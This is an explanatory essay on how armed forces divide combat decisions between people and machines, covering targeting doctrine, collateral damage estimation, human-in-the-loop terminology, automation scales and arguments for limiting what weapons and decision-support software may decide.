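# Which decisions military AI may take, and which belong to humans

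## How militaries divide decisions between people and machines

Armed forces let machines make some combat decisions and reserve others for people. Where to draw the line is now publicly disputed because software takes part in most stages of an attack, from spotting a vehicle on a drone feed to steering the weapon that hits it. Both this division and the rules officers use to divide decisions among themselves are much older than artificial intelligence (AI).

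A warship off a hostile coast might detect a missile skimming the water, perhaps half a minute away. If the captain has already set the ship's defences to automatic, the system classifies the object, aims and fires while the crew watch. Later that day, the same captain might see an enemy fuel depot in a nearby port. The ship's missiles could reach it, but the captain is not authorised to order that attack alone. Families live beside the quay, foreign ships are unloading, and the strike might bring another country into the war, so the request goes to a headquarters ashore, and perhaps on to a minister.

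Firing at the missile was a machine-level decision, which a system may make without a person approving that particular case, while attacking the depot was a human-level decision, which only a person with the authority may make. Under the standing rules of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit. A captain under such rules has the authority for self-defense from the start and can delegate the last and fastest part of it to a machine, but someone else has to grant authority over the port.

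### The steps of an attack

Outside self-defence, an attack normally passes through a targeting process, which soldiers also call the kill chain. It runs from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the result. In NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the planning has six phases. A commander sets objectives. Staff research candidate targets and check that each is lawful, and specialists match weapons to them. The commander then approves a ranked list, units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts measure the results, which feed the next round. Commands use a shorter sequence for a target that turns up during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. The US version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO adds "exploit" before "assess", for any opportunity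 the attack creates.

At the find step, sensors pick up something that may deserve attention. Satellites, drones and intercepted signals now yield far more data than analysts can read. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an essay on command, describes software that filters this data, flags anomalies and merges input from several sensors into one picture. The use of AI at this step is growing quickly. In an AFP report published by Gulf News as *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy pointed to the 2026 war against Iran, in which US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day.

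Fixing a target means confirming what it is and exactly where it is. NATO asks for "reasonable certainty" that it is a valid military objective. Some drones already do part of this work on board. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Tracking then continues until the attack is over. If the sensors lose the target, staff return to the fix step and sometimes to the beginning of the process. Software can also keep a small munition such as the Switchblade 600 pursuing a target its operator has chosen, even after the radio link fails.

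The formal decision to attack comes in the step confusingly named "target". Staff check the target against the law, the commander's orders and the list of places that forces may not strike. They estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and make sure no friendly unit is in the way. Computers do much of the arithmetic. US models use the target's size and hardness and the weapon's altitude and angle of fall to calculate the likely damage. NATO keeps its target lists in a shared software system, though it concedes that it depends on member states for some of the automated tools for detailed target work. Newer programs simulate several courses of action and compare the risks. Under the doctrine, all of this is advice, and a commander decides whether to approve the attack.

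At the engage step, the order reaches a crew or a weapon, and the people in charge keep watching in case the situation changes. Weapons vary widely in how much they do from here. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could correct their own flight paths after losing the radio signal, and they detonated on impact without a further command. Russia's V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. In the last step, assessment, analysts look at the damage and recommend whether to strike again. AI has also begun to automate or advise on work at this end of the chain, as Just Security noted of the war in Iran.

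The same person or machine may carry out several of these steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff observe that an aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete all six, with a much shorter round of coordination and approval. That makes it hard to say who decided on a given attack from the moment of approval alone. An officer who gives approval at the target step is relying on earlier answers about whether the object is a launcher, whether it is still there, and who lives next door, and software may have supplied most of those answers.

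### Weapons that select and software that recommends

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Neither definition requires AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that even an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in this sense, because it explodes when someone steps on it. AI has enabled autonomous weapons to identify more kinds of targets in more settings.

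Military writers describe the human role in terms of a loop. A person in the loop must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out. A person on the loop can stop a weapon that otherwise proceeds by itself. A person out of the loop can do neither once the weapon is on its way; Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, calls such systems "off-the-loop". The same hardware can be used in more than one of these ways. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", who can step in while the drone carries out the whole mission. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The difference lies in the procedure, which a military can change far faster than it can replace a fleet of drones.

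Outsiders may also find it hard to tell which arrangement was in force. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs such strikes.

The two kinds of system differ less in practice than on paper. An officer who accepts every recommendation a program makes is formally in the loop but adds very little. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked what supervision would ensure that operators exercise their own judgement instead of acting as a "rubber stamp". She noted that armies already use targeting software of this kind widely, while negotiations in Geneva concentrate on autonomous weapons. Wood argues more generally that a person who presses the release button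 may not understand the situation or the machine's limits well enough to have real control. He also makes the more contentious argument that someone who sets tight limits beforehand can control a weapon that nobody can recall.

### How commanders share out decisions among themselves

Armies had to settle which decisions junior officers may make long before the question arose for machines. They do this mainly through rules of engagement, the orders that state when, where and against whom a force may fight. Commanders at every level can write their own, but the standing US rules require these to comply with the law and with the rules of more senior commanders. Similarly, NATO's targeting guidance may be stricter than international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict) but never more permissive. Commanders can therefore narrow the permissions they receive from above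 but cannot widen them.

NATO defines target engagement authority as the authority granted to a commander to approve an engagement. If the terms allow, the holder may delegate it further, giving a subordinate the power to settle some questions within set limits. The governments of NATO's member states, sitting as the North Atlantic Council, approve the broad sets of targets. The alliance's top commander passes authority to the commander of the operation, who may pass some of it to the heads of the air, land and sea forces. For air strikes in support of ground troops, a commander may even let a controller near the fighting clear an aircraft to release its weapons in a specific engagement, though the commander remains responsible for the bomb. The stated principle is to delegate control "as low as is reasonably possible".

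The number of civilians the attack might kill often sets the limit on this delegation. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so commanders need a forecast of that harm, which they get from collateral damage estimation. The US method, which NATO also uses by default, has five levels in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by later editions. The analyst begins with a rough check and moves to finer ones. Tables based on weapons tests and computer models give the radius within which a weapon may do harm. If homes, schools or other protected places lie inside it, the analyst looks for a way to reduce the danger, such as a delayed fuse that lets the warhead bury itself before it explodes, or an aimpoint further from those places.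 If some risk remains, the analyst uses population density tables to estimate casualties at the fifth level.

In the 2015 edition, the estimate was then compared with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the rules of engagement set for each operation. If the cut-off was five, an estimate of six made the attack "5-High", and every 5-High target counted as "sensitive" and needed review higher up the chain of command. A target could also be sensitive for other reasons, such as blast effects that would cross a national border. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned analysts and commanders against treating the estimate as "ground truth", because the intelligence behind it may be wrong and weapons can miss. Analysts qualify in a five-day course, for which the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cite a July 2024 edition of the method.

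US doctrine dropped the cut-off value in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended such numbers because they force commanders to discuss in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous. Under the 2018 doctrine, the choice to authorise a strike or refer it upward does not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process". A fixed number is crude, but any person or computer could check whether an attack exceeds it. Without a fixed number, somebody has to judge whether a case is serious enough to send to a superior.

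Commanders can still refer a decision upward in either case. Under the 2018 US doctrine, attacks whose expected collateral damage exceeds the regional command's criteria go to the secretary of defense or the president. In NATO, a target beyond the operation commander's authority goes to the alliance's top commander, who can approve it, reject it or take it to the North Atlantic Council. Each member state can also refuse to let its own forces take part. Civilian casualties are only one reason for referral. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) gives the broader reason that a small tactical action can have a disproportionate strategic effect, so the chief of the defence force needs visibility and control of the process. Officers often call this "escalating" a decision, but "referring it upward" is clearer because conflict escalation means a rise in the intensity or scope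 of the fighting.

Referral takes too long for some targets. For these, NATO commanders make much of the decision in advance. They draw up a table that lists the kinds of urgent target, who may approve an attack on each and how much collateral damage that person may accept. When a missile launcher appears, the officer on duty only has to establish that it fits the table, because someone more senior has already judged what is worth attacking and how much harm to accept. Setting a ship's defences to automatic follows the same pattern, except that a machine checks whether the target fits.

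### Goals from above, methods from below

Most Western armies also aspire to the doctrine of mission command, under which a superior gives subordinates a goal and leaves the method to them. A company commander ordered to hold a bridge until dark chooses where to put the guns and when to counter-attack. NATO sums it up as "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution". The idea comes from the Prussian military reforms of the nineteenth century. Generals adopted it because battles had become too fast and too spread out for one person to direct. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, compared it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent and the superior agrees to allow wide freedom in how to do so. The opposite is detailed command, in which the superior also prescribes the method. Observers of the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion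 of Ukraine credited part of the Ukrainian army's tactical advantage to this difference.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises NATO's formula, pointing out that execution is decentralised even in the Russian system, so delegating only execution is nothing special. On this view, the superior should set the intent and leave everything else to subordinates. No army goes quite that far with lethal force. A lieutenant may be free to choose how to take a village but lack the authority to call an air strike on a house in it.

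AI could weaken this arrangement or strengthen it. A general who can watch every platoon on a screen will be tempted to direct them all, and some officers predicted as early as the 1990s that digital communications would end mission command. The same tools could instead give a junior commander the analysis that once required a headquarters staff, which is the outcome the essay favors. It also warns that what a machine carries out may not match what the commander meant. A good subordinate notices when orders no longer fit the situation and acts on the purpose behind them. Whether a machine can do the same matters a great deal to anyone who would give it a goal and a set of limits, as they would a human subordinate.

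Armies already divide decisions by level of command. Commanders set limits on what those below them may decide, and cases that exceed those limits go to a higher level. Extending this practice to machines raises three questions. What may a machine decide without a person approving the particular case? At what points can a person question, stop or change what it is doing? When a decision has to go higher, who makes it, how much time do they have, and how does that affect the fighting?

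## What counts as a machine decision, and how decisions are ranked

To limit what machines may decide, we first have to say when a machine has decided something. Experts on these weapons disagree about this, partly because one attack involves many decisions and they have different ones in mind. A workable test is to ask which questions were still open when the last human acted, and what settled them. If a crew had already chosen the target, place and time, the machine decided only how to steer. If nobody had yet chosen the target, and a sensor and a program picked it, the machine decided that too.

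Like US policy, the test does not depend on how clever the machine is. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive dating from 2012, covers both autonomous weapons and guided munitions that can select a target automatically. It defines weapons by what the operator does, not by how advanced the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress. International forums have not agreed on a definition.

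### Five cases

A soldier who buries a landmine chooses the field and the kind of mine, but not who will die there, when, or whether anyone will. When someone steps on the mine, a simple comparison between the pressure on a plate and a threshold determines whether it explodes. No one with authority makes that comparison, and it may happen decades after the war has ended.

A guided missile fired at a chosen ship leaves much less for the machine to decide. The crew know which ship they want to hit, roughly where it will be, and when the missile will arrive, to within a few minutes. The missile has to steer and identify which of the objects in front of its seeker is the ship the crew meant. That is trivial in an empty sea, but with a ferry close by or a decoy in the water, the missile's choice can determine who dies.

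Homing torpedoes are harder to classify. A submarine crew hear a ship and fire along its bearing, aiming to hit it. The torpedo listens for engine noise or sends out pulses of sound, then turns towards the best signal. If another ship has crossed the bearing in the meantime, the torpedo may hit that one instead. Many torpedoes trail a wire that lets the crew correct the mistake as long as the wire is intact. So whether the torpedo chose between targets depends on how many ships came within range of its sensor, which the crew may not have known when they fired.

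The crew of a loitering munition choose its search area, the description of its target and its hours of flight, but not a particular target. The munition flies a search pattern until it detects something that fits the description, such as an enemy radar, and then dives into it. At launch the crew do not know which radar it will hit or when, or whether it will hit anything, because that depends on which signal, if any, matches a stored profile. Schraagen recounts in *Bounded Autonomy* that the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz distinguished guided from autonomous weapons on this basis in 2015. On their account, the user of a guided weapon must know the specific target, while an autonomous weapon engages targets of a general class across a broad area.

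When an officer signs a target list produced by software, the signature covers several separate questions, such as whether a man on the list is a fighter and whether he is in a particular house that night. The officer settles only the questions on which he or she examines the evidence, and the software has already settled any that the officer approves after a glance. The test therefore has to be applied to each question separately, and "the last human" has to mean the last one who examined the evidence on that question.

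Intelligence software may settle some questions before anyone drafts a list of targets. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) urge people to stop arguing about military AI in general and to treat software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets. One of their examples of intelligence software comes from Clearview AI, which says it has gathered two billion faces from Russian social media and has offered its face-matching service to Ukraine. The service's reliability is unclear. If an analyst relied on such a match to identify a suspect, a later reviewer might check whether the suspect was a lawful target without asking whether the analyst had identified the right person.

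A reviewer also can't easily correct what the software leaves out. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) write that, before any human review began, early decision-support software in surveillance work had already narrowed the options people thought they had. They give no data, but this seems hard to avoid when a program reduces thousands of possible targets to twenty.

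### Deciding the rule and deciding the case

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive in 2023, places the human decision at the moment someone authorises force. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US ships since 1980. A person normally controls it, but the operator switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. By then a commander has authorised the defence of the ship, and the operator has judged that automatic fire is needed. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that uses a computer-vision program to look for its target after launch, and that nobody can overrule. A commander still authorises force and an operator still fires, so the missile differs from today's radar-guided missiles only in having a smarter seeker.

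Horowitz's harder cases are a future uncrewed jet ordered to attack enemy bombers in a war zone, and an autonomous tank. The commander who sends the jet remains accountable for what it shoots down. The tank would face such varied targets and surroundings that Horowitz expects people to supervise it closely and give it narrower missions.

Jan Maarten Schraagen, a Dutch specialist in how people work with machines, points out that "target selection" can mean what a weapon does after launch, or what people do months earlier when they write the target's characteristics into its software. A loitering munition attacks only the kinds of target that people have described in its software. In that sense people control it as they control a guided missile, and Schraagen concludes that the difference between the two is superficial.

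The opposing view is that a machine decides whenever the user does not know the specific target, time and place. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, described autonomous weapons this way in 2021. By this standard, a Phalanx in automatic mode makes decisions, and so would the bomber-hunting jet, even if a commander had briefed the mission carefully.

The two sides mostly agree about what the weapons do, but they disagree about whether choosing a rule amounts to deciding every case that falls under it. The same question arises when an officer checks a vehicle against NATO's table of urgent targets. The officer is applying someone else's rule, but still has to decide whether the vehicle is a missile launcher or a milk tanker, and mistaking a tanker for a launcher kills its driver. A machine in the officer's place makes that same decision, while the commander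 decides which rule it applies.

An example of Schraagen's own supports this. Close-in guns such as the Phalanx will also destroy friendly aircraft that match their criteria. The operator who switched the gun to automatic did not decide to shoot down a friendly helicopter, and neither did the engineer who wrote the profile. To call the result mere execution leaves the most important event in the story without an author. Horowitz is persuasive that an accountable human stands behind each of these weapons. That does not tell us who settled which question. His advice to supervise the tank more closely makes sense only if activation leaves something important for the tank to get wrong. (What the law means by those who "decide upon an attack" is a separate matter, which belongs with responsibility.)

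### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen's proposal of "bounded autonomy" is more useful than his claim that the distinction is superficial. He borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who held that human rationality is bounded, meaning that people reason well enough about simplified models of the world because they lack the knowledge and mental capacity to do more. Schraagen argues that a weapon likewise can act by itself only with respect to a simplified model of its surroundings, and within limits that people set when they choose targets, write orders and apply the law. He calls the weapon's ability to select and engage targets "platform autonomy", and reserves for humans "mission autonomy", which covers what the weapon should do and under which constraints. On this account, every weapon now in service has bounded autonomy, and a guided missile just has tighter bounds than a loitering munition.

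This moves the argument from labels to limits, which people can inspect. But a machine may still have decisions to make within a limit. An order to attack "that ship" leaves it almost nothing to decide, while "any radar in this valley before dawn" leaves it a good deal. Some limits are also easier for a machine to keep to than others. It can keep to a time limit with a clock, and to a boundary on a map with a navigation system if nobody jams it. A rule to attack only fighters is less secure because it depends on the machine's ability to recognise a fighter, which is the same judgement the rule is supposed to restrain.

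### Can a machine decide anything?

Some philosophers doubt that anything military AI does counts as deciding. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes three kinds of machine. An automatic machine, such as the Phalanx or a sentry gun that fires when someone crosses a line, responds directly to a stimulus. An autonomous machine may perform very complicated calculations, but only within a framework that people gave it. The third kind, a machine with autonomy, could reflect on its instructions and reject them, and only it would be an ethical agent in the full sense. No such weapon exists, and Bellaby thinks nobody should want one, because a weapon that could reject its orders would be too unpredictable to use.

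The engineer David Kaber sets a similarly high standard. In his framework, as Schraagen summarises it, an agent is autonomous only if it can keep functioning in its environment, needs no help from others and sets its own goals. Kaber concludes that nothing today is autonomous except in known and static environments. Schraagen objects that such a definition excludes every weapon now in use and would leave armies with "highly automated" weapons that are just as lethal.

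For the purpose of dividing authority, a machine can count as making a decision without deliberating. Two captains who toss a coin to choose ends have given up the choice, even though the coin doesn't deliberate. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit has left something else to determine where force is used. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) used this practical sense and counted any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous. In a 2016 study, summarised by the contractor Cougaar Software, the board, which advises the US defense secretary, defined autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity.

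Bellaby's doubt about whether machines are agents still matters for responsibility. If a machine is not an agent, it cannot be blamed, and Bellaby argues that people remain responsible for results they can neither predict nor stop. The doubt also bears on whether being killed by such a process wrongs a person, a question of dignity that cannot be settled with this thin notion of a decision.

### Software that directs many weapons

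Four of the five cases involve a single weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the single weapon is increasingly the wrong thing to focus on. It distinguishes the platform, meaning the drone and whatever it can do by itself, from the orchestration layer above it. Orchestration is software that merges sensor feeds, builds a shared picture, keeps aircraft out of each other's way and assigns tasks to hundreds or thousands of machines.

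Ukraine shows why armies want an upper layer of software to command their drones. It fields about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month. One small piloted drone may need three to six people to hit one target, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander. Ukraine's Delta software began in 2016 as a digital map drawn up by volunteers and now handles drone traffic, shows live video and identifies friendly forces. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to run the whole sequence from detection to the choice of weapon. They want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include this software because they argue that the lethal choice is made there.

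Inspecting a weapon can miss a machine decision made elsewhere. Suppose a program on a server picks one truck out of forty and sends the truck's coordinates to a drone. Inspectors who examined only the drone would find a weapon that flies to a target it has received, much like a guided missile. But if nobody reviewed the choice of truck, a machine decided what to attack. The existing US wording, "select and engage", seems able to cover the server as well, though officials have generally read it with the munition in mind.

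Some of what Bondar and Mande describe has not happened yet. In the Ukrainian and Russian strikes they discuss, a commander still makes the decision, and they acknowledge that nobody has fielded full autonomy, even on a drone. They ask for a rule about agents that select and engage targets, but then extend it to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That could include a program that schedules ammunition lorries. It is better to count only software that decides who or what a weapon will hit.

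The argument now bears on an actual policy revision, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year. A Just Security article calls for tighter definitions instead of a new structure. It criticizes the almost interchangeable use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "agentic warfare", and expresses doubt that the present categories are fine enough for platforms that use AI in new ways.

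### How much the machine does

Once we know a machine has made a decision, we still have to judge how much that matters. People often confuse two scales here, one for how much of the work the machine does and one for how much depends on the result.

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, sets out ten levels. In the wording that engineers now usually quote, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. Level 5 is a consent gate, where the computer acts only if a person says yes. Level 6 is a veto window, where it acts unless a person says no in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting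 for a person. It always reports back at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

A single number can't show that a system collects data without help but leaves every choice to its operator. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The target-list program would score high on acquisition and analysis and somewhere in the middle on choice, and it might play no part in the attack itself. A loitering munition in flight scores near the top on all four. These scores don't measure harm, since a list reviewed by an inattentive officer could lead to far more deaths than one munition searching for radars in a desert.

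Annett and Giordano offer a five-level scale that pays more attention to what happens to the person:

| Level | What the system does | The human role | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Sorts data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Too much confidence in the data |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Decides, with some reliance on the system | A narrowed view of the options |
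| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts them | Watches and can step in | Passive monitoring |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Blurred responsibility |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Absent at the moment of action | Loss of clarity about who commands |

They argue that risk rises when people stop engaging with what the system does, which can happen at any level of autonomy, and not simply because autonomy rises. This is plausible, and it explains why the officer who signs at a glance can be more worrying than the sailor who turns on a Phalanx and watches it. However, the table's scale mixes autonomy with the stakes of the decision, since its top level requires a complex environment and carries a risk of conflict escalation. A landmine acts wholly alone and nobody can recall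 it, yet it would probably not rank above level 4, because it does only one simple thing.

### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to stop classifying systems by level of autonomy. Its 2012 task force reviewed many department-funded studies of these levels and found them unhelpful and even counter-productive. A mission consists of many functions running at the same time, and people and computers divide the work differently in each. A drone may navigate by itself while a person chooses its target, so it operates at more than one level at once. That division also changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

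The board thought that the levels had also done practical damage. Engineers tried to move machines to higher levels and neglected the displays and tools that let operators check what the machines were doing. The resulting designs coped poorly with surprises, and commanders had to add staff to fill the gaps. The board thought these engineers had misread Sheridan, who had wanted a vocabulary for what was happening between person and computer at a given moment. It wrote that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and that people supervise every system to some degree. It thought the levels fed mistaken fears of uncontrolled machines.

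It asked designers to assign each function explicitly to people, computers or both, by echelon (the rung in the chain of command) and by phase of the mission, instead of using levels. At the lowest echelon, someone steers the vehicle and works its sensors. Above them, a section leader plans and replans, and a mission commander manages the whole situation. A computer might take over or share functions at any echelon. Designers should then consider the trade-offs. A planning program that produces the best answer in expected conditions may do badly when something unexpected happens, and one that follows a plan efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan has become useless.

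These objections are hard to answer when someone labels a whole drone "level 7". They are much weaker against a label for one function at one moment, which is what the board says Sheridan had in mind. The Pentagon had asked the task force for ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and the board's framework is limited to showing where a computer could take on more work. It does not cover which decisions a person should keep.

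### How much is at stake

The other scale ranks decisions by scope, from technical functions, such as trimming a wing or timing a fuse, through the single attack, the mission made up of several actions and the campaign, to the war as a whole. A decision's place on this scale does not depend on how much of it a machine handles. Planners can settle the course of a campaign with paper maps and no automation, while an autopilot working at the highest level of automation only keeps the aircraft straight.

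*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian paper, shows how an armed force might use stakes to set permissions. It describes a system of AI agents, programs that can plan, query databases and use other software over many steps. The agents have the most freedom in administrative work, where they may gather and combine non-sensitive data but can only produce reports. In strategic work they may produce analyses and scenarios, but generals and the defence ministry make every decision. In operational work they may propose courses of action, which the commander must approve. In tactical work they may issue alerts and suggestions, but anything that affects a weapon stays under direct human control.

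This design has no prototype. The designers limit each agent's freedom according to the effects of a decision as well as its rank in the chain of command. The tactical agent may be working for a lieutenant, but its advice directly informs the use of a weapon, so they restrict it more than an agent that compares suppliers for a ministry. A usable ranking of decisions has to consider both factors too.

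### Ranking a decision

Five features mostly determine how a decision is ranked. Scope is how many people, units and later choices the decision affects. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo it, and how much effort or loss that would involve. Need for context is how much a good decision depends on facts the sensors don't capture, such as a local truce or a funeral. A decision involves value judgement when people could know all the facts and still reasonably disagree, as they do about how much civilian harm a military gain can justify. The last feature is the time available, which limits who can make the decision.

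There is more reason to reserve a decision for a person, usually a more senior one, when its scope is wide, its effects are permanent, or it depends heavily on context or value judgements. A shortage of time is a reason to let a machine decide. Horowitz's rule of thumb, which is about context, is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working without loss of human accountability. Ships and aircraft, for example, are easier to identify than individual fighters in a town.

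The table below applies the five features to eight decisions. The last column gives the conclusion they support before any separate moral objection to machines that kill is considered.

| Decision | Scope | Reversible? | Need for context | Value judgement | Time | Where the features point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route a drone around a storm | Technical function | Yes | Little | None | Minutes | Machine-level |
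| Fire at a missile closing on a warship at sea | Single attack | No | Little in open water | Slight | Seconds | Machine-level, once a person has activated the defence |
| Move a surveillance drone to another sector | Mission | Mostly | Some | Some, as one unit loses cover | Minutes | Machine-level, if a person can reverse it |
| Jam a hostile drone's radio link over a town | Single attack | Mostly | Some, as ambulances may use nearby frequencies | Some | Seconds | Machine-level, within set frequencies and times |
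| Attack any enemy radar in a search area | Single attack | No | Depends on the area | Moderate | Minutes | Disputed |
| Put a named person on a target list | Single attack | Only until the strike | A great deal | Heavy | Hours or days | Human-level |
| Extend an air campaign to power stations | Campaign | Barely | A great deal | Very heavy | Days or weeks | Human-level, at a senior echelon |
| Open hostilities | War | No | A great deal | Very heavy | Usually days, sometimes minutes | Human-level, for the national leadership |

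The radar case is disputed because it covers very different situations. Deciding to attack a radar on an uninhabited island requires little context. If the same model is on the roof of an apartment block, a commander must weigh the value of destroying it against the harm to the people inside. If the system cannot tell the two situations apart, the person who chooses the search area has to do so before launch.

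### When the criteria conflict

Shortage of time often conflicts with the other features of a decision. Suppose sensors show missiles heading for a capital and the leadership has ten minutes. The short time is a reason to use a machine, but all the other features are reasons to leave the decision to a head of government. Annett and Giordano sensibly recommend deeper human involvement when risk is high and more autonomy when time is short, but their advice conflicts when both are true. The United States has chosen human involvement for nuclear weapons, and its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which Horowitz cites, keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them.

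This seems true well beyond nuclear weapons. A person who is short of time may fail to give a good answer, but that does not show that a machine will give one. Commanders may be able to settle part of the question beforehand, or gain time by moving ships and dispersing aircraft so that nobody has to reply at once. A machine's answer is useful where the question is narrow enough for people to have tested how the machine handles it, as with a missile approaching a ship in open water.

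Scope and value judgement can also conflict, so a decision made at the lowest level of command can still be a poor candidate for a machine. For example, when a car fails to slow down at a checkpoint, a private, the most junior person in the army, has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is attacking or confused. The decision concerns only one car, but it is irreversible and depends heavily on context, because the driver may not have seen the sign or may be rushing a child to hospital. Armies leave such difficult decisions to privates because privates are at the scene.

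Reversibility can be a misleading way to rank decisions when an opponent is watching. A program that manages a fleet could turn several warships towards a disputed strait and turn them back an hour later with the ships unharmed, but the neighbouring state may have mobilised its army during that hour. A ranking based only on the fleet's own actions would place this decision close to moving a surveillance drone, because it leaves out how other governments may interpret the decision.

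Small decisions can also add up to campaign-level ones. If a program assigns thousands of drones a day, each assignment may look like a routine matter for a single mission, but together they determine which towns have air cover and which parts of the front run short. A single setting can also affect a whole campaign. Suppose that recognition software labels a vehicle a launcher when it is 80 per cent confident, and someone lowers the figure to 70. The change looks technical, but in later attacks the army would be likely to miss fewer launchers and kill more lorry drivers by mistake. The person responsible for the campaign should review such a change, but an army that ranked only individual strikes would leave it to the technician who maintains the software.

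## The argument for keeping machine decisions at the lowest possible level

Many people who accept that machines will make some decisions in war want to keep those decisions at the lowest possible level. They would let a machine steer a missile or shoot down an incoming rocket, but have a person pick the targets and senior people run the campaign. Salisbury (2021) made an early version of this argument in *Warbots*, a review of Kenneth Payne's book *I, Warbot*. He concluded that armed forces should consider AI only "in tactics, not in strategy", because strategy calls for a kind of creativity that machines lack.

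That reason has aged badly. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading AI models reasoned about strategy with some sophistication when they had to make the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. An argument that depends on machines being stupid would need revising every few months, so the version worth testing is one that could hold even if they are clever. It has four premises and a conclusion:

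1. A mistake in a broader decision does more harm before anyone notices it.
2. Engineers can specify and test a narrow task, but not a broad one.
3. Broader decisions depend more on context and values.
4. Authority, once delegated, is hard to take back.
5. So machines should settle only the narrowest questions that the task requires.

### How far one mistake reaches

The first premise concerns what the analyst Paul Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares four radar-hunting weapons with the same seeker and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile, fired at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes and can hit only what lies in front of it. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two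 and a half hours, so it is more likely to find something it mistakes for a radar, though it can hit only one thing. A drone that carries several missiles and needs approval for each attack gives its controller a chance to stop after the first error. If the same drone did not need approval, it could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

Suppose a force carries out 1,000 attacks on rocket launchers. People have chosen the category of target, and a machine identifies each target with a 2 per cent chance of error. If the errors are independent, the machine will misidentify about 20 targets, and the total will nearly always fall between 10 and 30.

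Now suppose that the machine also chooses the category. It identifies objects perfectly, but there is a 2 per cent chance that it has chosen the wrong category, such as lorries that carry well-drilling rigs. The average is again 20 wrong attacks, but in practice either none of the attacks are wrong or all 1,000 are. A force can apologise for 20 mistakes and keep fighting, whereas 1,000 attacks on drilling rigs might leave a province without water and drive away the government's allies.

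If officers check the results after 50 attacks, and stop if they find they are hitting the wrong kind of thing, they limit the second loss to 50 wrong attacks and reduce its average from 20 to one. The same check does little about the independent errors, because it will find about one mistake on average, and none more than a third of the time. Officers who carry on should expect about 19 more. With the check, the broader machine decision does less harm on average than the thousand narrow ones.

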